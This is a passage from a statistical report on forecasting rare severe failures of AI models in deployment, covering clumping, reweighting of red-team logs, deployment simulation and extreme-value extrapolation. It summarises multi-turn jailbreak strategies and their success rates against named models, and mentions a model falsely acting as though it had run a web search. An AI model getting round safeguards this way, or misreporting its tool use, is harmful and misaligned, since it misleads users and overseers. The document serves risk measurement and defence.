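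Cluster-robust standard errors are the most direct way to account for clumping. The version in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group. The sum of these terms is large when results in a group tend to be high or low together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

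The correction raises the standard error of the failure rate in the developer's log from 1.7 to 3.1 per 100,000 when sessions are the groups. The usual 95% interval around 6 per 100,000 then runs from just below zero to 12. A failure rate can't be negative, so the approximation fails here. *LUCID* (2026), which uses such standard errors to study mistakes in language model reasoning, notes that the method needs enough clusters that no single one dominates. In this log, the largest burst accounts for 42% of the estimated variance. With several dozen clumps, the method would suit a developer who needs the expected number of failures, for example to decide how many reviewers to hire.

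A mixed model can serve the same purpose by giving each group its own random shift up or down and estimating how large these shifts usually are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this matches the cluster-robust calculation if results are equally correlated in every group. If some groups are much more repetitive than others, the cluster-robust formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses one pooled value for all groups. Users differ greatly in how much they retry, so the cluster-robust calculation is usually the safer choice for a chat log.

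Kaur uses the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. For groups of m results with correlation ρ, it is 1 + (m - 1)ρ. If each of the developer's sessions has ten queries, ρ is about 0.24 and the design effect is 3.2. Using the design effect in place of the mean clump size makes the forecast much too low when clump sizes vary widely, because for rare failures it equals the mean size of the clump around a randomly chosen failure. Here the mean clump size is 3, so the substitution would change the forecast only from 18% to 17%.

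Kaur also warns against dividing the sample size by the design effect and then calculating an exact binomial interval. That interval requires a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is usually neither whole nor a count of real trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations (GEE) instead.

GEE is a kind of regression for grouped data that estimates how an average depends on conditions such as the model version. It starts from a rough assumption about the correlation within groups, but its standard errors remain valid in large samples even if that assumption is wrong. Kraishan (2026) used it in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* to study AI agents whose software tools malfunction. Six models ran 1,920 trials on only 24 different tasks, so Kraishan grouped the trials by task.

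When a tool gave a plausible but wrong value, the agents treated it as a problem in 58.8% of 374 trials. Resampling whole tasks gave a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%. If the trials had been independent, the interval would have been about 54% to 64%. Kraishan then used GEE to compare conditions. Agents usually recovered from a malfunction about as often as two fault-free runs of the same task agreed with each other, and only the complete loss of a tool clearly made recovery less likely. A developer could also use GEE to test whether failures are more common in one language than another, but four clumps would be too little data for a useful answer.

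The beta-binomial model is the closest alternative to clumping because it can also give the chance of at least one failure. It assumes that each session has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and that queries within the session fail independently with that probability. Its two parameters are the average failure rate and the correlation within sessions.

The estimated chance of a failure depends on how the developer fits the beta distribution. Suppose again that the log has 20,000 sessions of ten queries each. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable, gives an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 sessions. Matching the observed failure rate and correlation instead gives 26%. This estimate is higher because the distribution fitted this way implies that about 5.9 logged sessions should have had a failure,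 when only four did.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that the beta-binomial model improves on assuming independence but can still be overconfident. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated judgements by language models to estimate how often the models judge wrongly, then compared the estimates with human labels. On one benchmark, a binomial model, which treats the judgements as independent, gave intervals about one-twelfth as wide as the beta-binomial model's. The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, while the beta-binomial model underestimated it in 26. On a harder benchmark, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained the true rate of false acceptances in only 57% of settings.

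The beta-binomial model is more useful than a clump count when group sizes are about to change. Suppose the next 10,000 queries will arrive as 500 sessions of 20 instead of 1,000 sessions of ten. The clump rate from the old log no longer applies, since there will be half as many sessions and each will have more chances to fail. The model fitted by maximum likelihood gives a 12% chance of at least one failure, provided that failure probabilities have the same distribution across the longer sessions as across the shorter ones.

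## Carrying the estimate from a test log to deployment

A developer can't simply apply the clump rate from a pre-release test to deployment. Users will send different queries from the testers, which changes the failure rate p, and group them differently, which changes the extremal index θ. The clump rate is θp, so either change alters the chance of at least one severe failure.

### Converting the clump rate when p stays the same

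Suppose testers draw their prompts at random from the traffic that users will send. The failure rate p is then the same in the test and in deployment, and only the grouping differs. The clump rate is θ(test) × p in the test and θ(deployment) × p in deployment. Dividing one by the other cancels p, so

deployment clump rate = test clump rate × θ(deployment)/θ(test).

This matters most when a test repeats each prompt many times. Say the testers draw 1,000 prompts and sample 50 outputs for each, or 50,000 in all. They find 60 severe failures, 20 on each of three prompts. The failure rate is 60/50,000 = 0.0012, θ(test) is 3/60 = 1/20, and the test clump rate is 3/50,000 = 0.00006.

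Suppose 1,000 unconnected users send one query each. These users don't repeat prompts, so θ(deployment) is 1 and the conversion multiplies the test clump rate by 20. This gives 1.2 expected clumps and a 70% chance of at least one failure. Using the test clump rate without converting it would wrongly give 0.06 expected clumps and a 6% chance. If users retry enough to produce clumps with a mean size of 3, θ(deployment) is 1/3 and the chance for 1,000 queries is 33%.

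The 70% estimate is imprecise because only three prompts failed, even though the test sampled 50,000 outputs. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If every failing prompt fails in about 20 of 50 outputs, that interval means the chance for the 1,000 unconnected users could be from 22% to 97%. Testing more prompts would narrow this range, but sampling more outputs per prompt would barely change it.

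We can't estimate θ(deployment) from the test. The obvious source is an unbroken log from the previous model, but θ also depends on the model. In the earlier example, 500 users each send 20 variants of one request. If the old model failed on half the variants inside the failure region, θ was 0.10. If the new model fails on only 10% of them, θ is 0.44. Combining the new failure rate with the old θ gives a 1.0% chance of at least one failure, but the correct figure is 4.3%. A repair that makes the model fail on fewer variants inside the failure region also makes clumps smaller, which raises θ, so using the old θ overstates the improvement.

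### Why a red-team log gives no deployment probability

With a red-team log, p also changes in deployment, by an unknown factor that depends on how well the testers chose their inputs. Suppose 5% of their prompts cause a severe failure. The log doesn't show how often users send prompts like the testers'. If they do so once in 1,000 queries and nothing else fails, the deployment rate is 5 per 100,000 queries. If they do so once in 100,000, it is 5 per 10 million.

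Prompt selection can also distort comparisons between models. One set of jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. As one would expect, those earlier models refuse less often on this set.

A developer can try to estimate the conversion factor from past releases, as Williams and colleagues did for nine categories of disallowed content. For each category, they used three earlier models to fit a straight line between the logarithm of the failure rate on picked prompts and the logarithm of the production rate, then predicted GPT-5.4's production rate. For violent content, they predicted 12.1 per 100,000, close to the actual 13.7. They predicted 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the actual rate was 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, where it was 4.6. None of the three earlier models had failed on any of the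 picked extremism prompts, so those results provided no basis for fitting a line. Even in the other categories, three points are very few for fitting one.

Kaur compared the text of two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was about 0.18 among prompts within the benchmarks and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble the queries of real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such queries.

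A red-team campaign can still be good evidence about the model. Kaur describes a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unacceptably risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unacceptably risky fall by a factor of nine. If the same campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Estimating these success rates requires trying the campaign on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

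### Reweighting the test log

If the developer knows how much more often each input appears in the test than in deployment, it can correct for the selection, as Kim and colleagues did with their maths problems. Let T(x) be the probability that a test query is x, D(x) the probability that a deployment query is x, and s(x) the elicitation probability of x. The deployment failure rate is

p(deployment) = Σ D(x) s(x) = Σ T(x) × [D(x)/T(x)] × s(x).

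The last expression is an average over test queries, with each query weighted by D(x)/T(x). The developer can therefore estimate p(deployment) by adding up the weights of the failures in the test and dividing by the number of test queries.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to outputs instead of inputs. They sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They can calculate this ratio because a language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce. But no one can calculate the probability that users will send a particular prompt, so a developer has to sort queries into kinds and estimate how common each kind is by classifying a random sample of traffic.

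The table gives a hypothetical example with 2,000 test queries.

| Kind of query | Share of test | Share of deployment | Weight | Failures in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak template | 50% | 0.05% | 0.001 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Direct harmful request | 30% | 0.5% | 0.017 | 6 of 600 |
| Ordinary question | 20% | 99.45% | 5.0 | 0 of 400 |

The raw failure rate in the test is 3.3%. The reweighted rate is (60 × 0.001 + 6 × 0.017)/2,000, or about 8 per 100,000. Reweighting corrects only p, because we can't infer how users will group their queries from the order of queries in a red-team log. With θ = 1/3 from a deployment log, we expect 0.27 clumps in the next 10,000 queries, which gives a 23% chance of at least one severe failure.

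This estimate is much less certain than it looks. A single failure among the 400 ordinary questions would have added about 250 per 100,000 to the rate, roughly 30 times the whole estimate. With no failures in 400, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary questions is still 0.75%, which puts the upper limit on the overall rate at about 750 per 100,000. Testing 100,000 ordinary questions without a failure would lower the overall limit to about 11 per 100,000.

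Very large weights make the estimate unreliable because it then depends mostly on a few queries. Angell and colleagues address this for outputs by mixing the unsafe model with the real one when sampling. A tester can likewise draw a fixed share α of the test from real traffic. Then T(x) is at least αD(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. If a fifth of the test comes from real traffic, the largest possible weight is 5.

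Mixing in real traffic also helps with inputs that the test would otherwise never cover. Reweighting requires every input that can fail in deployment to have some chance of appearing in the test. If T(x) is zero where D(x) is not, failures on x are missing from the sum and no weight can restore them. For example, Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with attached files. Suppose a developer's test has no queries with files, but 1% of queries in deployment include one, and 1 in 100 of those fails. These failures add 10 per 100,000 to the true rate, more than the entire reweighted estimate of 8 per 100,000.

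Sorting queries into kinds also works only if the testers' prompts of each kind lead to failures about as often as the users' prompts do. Small differences in wording can make these rates differ widely. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia. For the riskiest of 25 harmless rewordings, the chance was 19%. Any sensible classification would treat both versions as the same kind. Narrower kinds reduce the problem but leave fewer test queries in each.

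### Replaying real conversations

Replaying real traffic removes most of the need for weights. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They pick a random user message from conversations with an existing model, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply under fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of the new model's rate of that fault, and the same grader measures the actual rate after release.

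The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as assisting self-harm or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included invented facts and deceptive claims about tool use. Most of these faults are less serious than a severe failure as defined here, but the study is the best available evidence on how well failure rates in a test predict those in deployment.

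Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. An error of that size in the clump rate would move an 18% forecast to about 12% or 26%.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, for example, invented facts were about 70 times as common as extremist content. Any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of the previous release, GPT-5.2.

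Williams and colleagues preregistered this comparison, publishing their hypothesis and scoring rule before looking at the results. They predicted that the simulation would beat the previous release's rates. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, partly because a copying error greatly understated the previous release's rate for invented facts.

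The scoring rule gives most weight to common faults, and invented facts had a large effect on the result. The simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000, the previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. Without this category, the average score would have favoured the simulation. In the 11 categories of harmful content and treatment, the two methods did almost equally well. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was closer than the old rate in 8 of those 11 categories. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it makes sense to look at both forecasts and investigate when they differ.

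The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If cases were independent, the chance of at least one in 10,000 replies would be 16% at the predicted rate and 97% at the actual rate. Reusing the previous release's rate of 11.0 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about three.

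To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own production conversations. The users and the model were then the same as in production, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment or from chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since replaced the sampling system that Williams and colleagues suspected was the main cause.

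For severe failures, it also matters whether the forecasts are too high or too low. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories of harmful content and treatment. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6, while encouragement of emotional dependence was three times as common as predicted. A developer whose past forecasts show this pattern should raise the next one to correct for it.

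Outside researchers who can't replay private conversations can use public ones instead. Replacing recent ChatGPT traffic with 100,000 WildChat conversations raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a fairly small increase given that the WildChat conversations were with much older models. OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic, and the one for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

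### Rates that drift within one deployment

Failure rates can change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The rate for the median category varied more within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, but the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so we can't attribute all of the variation to users.

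Drift violates the stationarity condition behind the clumping formula. Suppose a three-month log has an average clump rate of 0.00002 per query, but the rate in the last month was twice that. If the higher rate continues, the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 queries is 33%, not 18%. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. This is good advice for common faults, but if the whole log contains only four clumps of severe failures, the last month may contain only one or two. For severe failures, a developer could estimate the clump rate from the whole log and use related but more common failures to judge whether it has recently risen.

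### Users who try again

Deployment simulation replaces only one reply at a time, so the new model's answers can't affect what the user does next, including whether they retry after a refusal. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks for help with a particular crime. The old model always complied, so each of these users sent one request. The new model refuses 80% of the time. Replaying the old requests gives 0.2 expected failures per 10,000 users, or an 18% chance of at least one.

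In deployment, refused users may try again. If they make up to five attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, 67% of them will succeed. The expected number of failures per 10,000 users is then 0.67, and the chance of at least one is 49%. These users stop once they succeed, so every clump has size 1. Their retries therefore raise p but leave θ at 1.

Replaying logged messages can also overcount failures. Suppose the old model refused a user five times and the new one would comply each time. Replaying all five messages to the new model gives five failures, but in deployment the user would probably have stopped after the first.

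In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That is reassuring for average rates in ordinary traffic, where few people retry a harmful request, but it is weaker evidence about severe failures, because those few people may cause most of them. A developer can check by measuring how often users of the old model retried after a refusal and applying that rate to the new model's refusals.

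### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who learn from a model's answers create a deeper problem for reweighting, because D(x) then depends on the model. Suppose half the jailbreak queries in the earlier table use a template that works 1% of the time and half use one that works 11% of the time, which gives the 6% average seen in the test. Once attackers discover which template works better, they may all switch to it. If its success also attracts ten times as many attackers, the overall failure rate rises from 8 to 60 per 100,000. θ may also fall, because many of the new attempts will come soon after someone posts the template online.

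One could reweight whole conversations instead of single queries. Angell and colleagues outline a multi-turn version of their method, in which a simulated user responds to each reply. The accuracy of the result is limited by how realistic the simulated user is. For a log of testers' conversations, the weight would be a product of ratios, one for each message. If testers are three times as likely as users to send each of five messages, a conversation with all five has a weight of 1/243. Small errors in the ratios also multiply.

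A simpler approach is to specify how the attacker behaves and estimate the risk for that attacker alone. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, do this with a method called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 chemical or biological and 40 concerning cybercrime. For each goal they generated 100 related but less openly harmful queries and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four ways of choosing five queries in a row:

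- Choose queries at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak text to each.
- Follow links between related queries.
- Follow links to a final query that is close to the harmful goal.
- Adapt to the model's replies, favouring queries closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

For each goal and each way of choosing, they ran 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic. Each conversation counts as one trial, so dependence among its five turns does not invalidate the confidence interval. In the clumping formula, the conversation is the unit and θ is 1.

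The table shows some of the 95% intervals for the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic reply. Each interval is a median over the goals in its subject.

| Model | Subject | Random, with some jailbreaks | Ending close to the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chemical and biological | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cybercrime | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
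| DeepSeek-R1 | Chemical and biological | 55.4% to 82.1% | 22.9% to 50.8% | 21.2% to 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cybercrime | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The most effective attack depends on the model. Adding jailbreak texts worked best against DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to related questions that approached the goal step by step. Testing with only the jailbreak texts would have made Claude look considerably safer on cybercrime than it was.

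Wang and colleagues also compared their intervals with simpler tests. For Claude and cybercrime, they examined 160 combinations of a goal and a way of choosing queries. In 95 of them, the lower end of the interval was more than five percentage points above the success rate of single queries. But a five-turn conversation gives the model five chances to fail. When they compared the intervals with a fixed set of five-turn conversations instead, the lower end was more than five points higher in only 16 combinations. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from comparing a rate per query with a chance per conversation.

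These intervals apply only to conversations drawn by the stated rule from the stated queries, with GPT-4o as the judge, and not to users or to attackers with a different strategy. To estimate a deployment probability, the developer must also know how often such attacks occur. For one cybercrime goal, the interval is 19.5% to 46.7%. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is an attack of this kind, a million conversations have an 86% to 99% chance of at least one catastrophic reply from these attacks. If the share is 1 in 10 million, the chance is 2% to 5%.

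OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that adapt over several turns, and scored it by how many attempts they were allowed. If they are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if none produces unsafe help. The failure rate is therefore the chance of at least one failure in n attempts, and needs no correction for clumps among them. To turn it into a deployment forecast, the developer must estimate how many such attackers there will be and how often each will try, and must allow for the released product's additional safeguards, which OpenAI switched off for the test.

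## When the log contains no severe failure

Suppose the developer fixes the weakness behind the four bursts, tests the new version on 100,000 queries from ordinary traffic, and sees no severe failures. With no clumps, M is 0 and the formula 1 - exp(-nM/N) gives a 0% chance of a failure over any future period. But a model that fails occasionally can get through 100,000 queries by luck, so a clean log can only put an upper limit on the clump rate.

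### The limit from a clean log

If the clump rate is r, the chance of no clump in N queries is exp(-Nr). The 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

exp(-Nr) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

At any higher rate, more than 95% of logs this long would contain a clump. Kaur credits the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For the new version, the limit is 3 clumps per 100,000 queries. The expected number of clumps in the next 10,000 queries is then at most 0.3, and the chance of at least one severe failure is at most 26%. In general, the limit on the chance is 1 - 0.05^(n/N), where n is the number of queries in the forecast period and N is the number in the log. This limit is 95% when the forecast period is as long as the log. To lower the limit for the next 10,000 queries to 5%, the developer would need a log of about 584,000 queries with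 no severe failure.

The 26% is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Averaging over plausible clump rates gives a lower estimate, but it depends heavily on the prior, with 4.7% from the Jeffreys prior and 9.1% from the uniform prior. The choice of prior mattered less when the log had four clumps, and the same two priors gave 20% and 22%.

Because failures clump, the clean log is also only modest evidence that the repair worked. The old version had four clumps in 200,000 queries, so it would average two in 100,000 and have none about 14% of the time. If the developer had treated the old failures as independent, they would have expected six in 100,000 queries and calculated only a 0.25% chance of a clean log without a successful repair.

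Kaur measures the evidence from a clean log by comparing two hypotheses, such as a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. A clean test of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate over a 0.05% rate by 0.77, which is hardly any change. Even 100,000 independent trials without a failure can't halve the odds unless the higher rate is at least 1.4 per 100,000. If failures come in clumps with θ = 1/3, that threshold triples to about 4 per 100,000. Clean tests are much more useful for common failures. With 299 independent prompts and no failure, we can put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

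The limit also assumes that the grader would have caught any clump. If every clump is a single failure and the grader misses 24% of these, as in the AIRBench check, the limit on the clump rate rises from 3/N to 3/(0.76N). The limit for the next 10,000 queries is then 33%. A clean log sets no limit for a type of failure that the grader can't recognise at all.

The upper limit also depends on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an AI evaluation procedure in which none of 20 components triggered a false positive, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate. Counting each combination of component and test condition separately gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components. If results for the same component tend to agree, the finer count lowers the limit without adding much information.

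### When deployment groups queries differently

The clump rate is θp, so a clean log shows that θp is below about 3/N. If queries in deployment arrive in the same groups as in the test, θp is also the clump rate in deployment, and the developer doesn't need to know θ. The limit on the failure rate itself does depend on θ:

p < 3/(θN).

With θ = 1/3, the failure rate of the new version could be as high as 9 per 100,000. A developer who needs the expected number of failures should use this looser limit.

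A test with no severe failures can be almost worthless if failures clump differently in deployment. Suppose the 100,000 test queries were 2,000 user prompts with 50 outputs each, and a prompt that produces any failures usually produces about 20. Then θ is 0.05 in the test, and the failure rate could be as high as 60 per 100,000. If clumps in deployment average only two failures, θ there is 0.5, and the clump rate could be as high as 30 per 100,000. The expected number of clumps in the next 10,000 queries could then be as high as three, so the upper limit on the chance of at least one failure is 95%, instead of the 26% it would be if clumps were the same size as in the test.

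The table shows this limit for other combinations, with the same failure rate in the test and in deployment.

| θ in the test | θ = 0.05 in deployment | θ = 0.5 in deployment | θ = 1 in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

A tester can avoid most of this problem by using more prompts and fewer outputs per prompt. With 100,000 different prompts and one output each, θ in the test is 1, and the limit for the same deployment falls from 95% to 14%.

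Even if θ in the test is unknown, it must be at least 1/50, because with 50 outputs per prompt no clump can contain more than 50 failures. This means p is at most 3/2,000. Testing 2,000 prompts with one output each would give the same limit on p, so in the worst case the other 49 outputs per prompt don't lower it.

### Borrowing θ from milder failures

A clean log has no severe failures to group, so the developer has to estimate θ from something else, and milder failures are the obvious choice. If the grader gives scores from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as severe, the developer can group the outputs that scored 3 or 4, once for the test and once for deployment. This assumes that severe failures clump about as much as milder ones. Statisticians who forecast floods higher than any on record make a similar assumption when they estimate θ at a lower water level.

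The assumption can fail because severe failures may be grouped differently from milder ones. Suppose the θ values of 0.05 and 0.5 in the last example came from milder failures, in clumps of 20 and 2. If the prompt determines severity, the failures in a clump are either all severe or all mild. Severe failures then have the same two values of θ, and the limit is 95%.

Suppose instead that each failure has an independent 1% chance of being severe. A test clump of 20 failures then contains 0.2 severe failures on average, and the probability that it contains at least one is 1 - 0.99^20 = 0.182. For severe failures, θ in the test is about 0.182/0.2 = 0.91. The same calculation for deployment clumps of two gives 0.995. The two values are almost equal, and the limit falls from 95% to 28%.

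The milder failures may show which case is closer to the truth. If outputs that scored 4 are concentrated in a few clumps, severity probably depends on the prompt. If they are scattered at random among the 3s, the second case is more plausible. The developer can also estimate θ with cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4 and see whether it changes. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a language model. If the data don't show which case is more likely, the developer should report the higher limit.

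How people respond to a failure can also depend on its severity. A user who gets a crude joke may ask for 20 more, while a company may suspend an account after one set of weapon instructions, which keeps that clump to one failure. Severe failures can instead form larger clumps than mild ones if they come mainly from attackers who retry, while ordinary users cause mild failures by accident, one at a time.

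### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A clean log doesn't distinguish a prompt that had a 1% chance of failing from one that had almost none. Jones and colleagues use this missing information to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability s of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = -log(-log s), which rises as s rises.
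3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is -(log n + b)/a, which converts back to an elicitation probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold then falls almost linearly as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way.

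The table gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 test queries. The ten highest scores cover the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk. To forecast it, they draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured distribution for ordinary queries and the line for queries rarer than 1 in m. They then calculate the aggregate risk with the product formula for queries with different elicitation probabilities.

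In the example, the mean elicitation probability is about 1.3 per million, so 100,000 queries have a 12% chance of at least one failure. About nine-tenths of this risk comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, for which the forecast relies on the line. A clean log with one output for each of the 1,000 queries would be almost useless here, because the upper limit it gives for the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 queries is practically 100%.

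For the chemical and biological queries, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

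For aggregate risk, the average error with 1,000 test queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error of that size in the example's expected number of failures would change the 12% estimate to as little as 0.7% or as much as 93%.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. This probability leaves out harmful replies that are worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

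The line can also miss an entire kind of risky input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tests the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic and counts a reply as a failure if it begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that this happens when deployment includes a rare kind of input missing from the test. In one experiment, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

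If severe failures come from such a rare kind of input, milder failures on common inputs are also a poor guide to θ. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so a developer would need to check the result with measurements that the training didn't use.

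### Where θ enters the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. If queries come in groups, the forecast needs a correction that uses one value of θ for the highest elicitation probability and a different value for the chance of a failure.

Suppose 5,000 users each send one query 20 times, for 100,000 queries in all. Only 5,000 of these queries are different, so θ for high elicitation probabilities is 1/20. In the example above, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability falls from 1.7% to 0.1%.

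The chance of at least one failure falls only from 12% to 11%, though. Most risky queries in the example have such low elicitation probabilities that they rarely fail twice in 20 tries, so θ for failures is about 0.88. Setting θ to 1/20 in the clumping formula would wrongly give a chance of 0.7%.

### Importance sampling and rewritten requests

Measuring a low elicitation probability by ordinary sampling takes many outputs. If a prompt produces a harmful output once in 10,000 tries, 500 outputs have only a 5% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use importance sampling, in which they sample from an unsafe version of the model and reweight the results. They create the unsafe version by partly removing an internal activity pattern associated with refusal. If it gives harmful replies 20% of the time, 500 outputs contain about 100 of them. If those 100 have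 an average weight of 1/2,000, their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs per prompt. Their comparison for harmful requests left out prompts whose 10,000 outputs contained no harm, so it doesn't directly check the smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models.

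The paper also shows that a single clean output can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply.

Even many clean outputs for one prompt give little assurance about the same request worded differently. A tester who sampled 10,000 of Phi-4's replies to the xenophobia request mentioned earlier would almost certainly see no failure and could put the elicitation probability below 0.03%. For one rewording of that request, the probability is 19%. In a test with 100 outputs per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests. With the riskiest of 25 rewordings for each request, the figure was 61%.

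Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to forecast the risk of "unseen queries". They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, or 7,725 queries, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. They don't mention keeping rewordings of the same request together. If they assigned each query separately, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request ended up in the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500, so nearly all the "unseen" queries would be new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

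Splitting the wordings at random tests a much easier forecast than one for new requests. Suppose only one of the 309 requests is dangerous, in all its wordings. A random split would put seven or eight of those wordings in the evaluation set, enough to estimate how common they are. If whole requests were assigned instead, there would be a 70% chance that the dangerous request was missing from the evaluation set. A developer who wants to forecast the risk of new requests should therefore keep all rewordings of a request in the same set.

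### Other ways to estimate rare failures

The failure rate p depends on how often users send risky prompts and how often those prompts produce harm. Several recent methods vary only the prompts, or only the outputs for a fixed prompt, so each measures only one of these factors.

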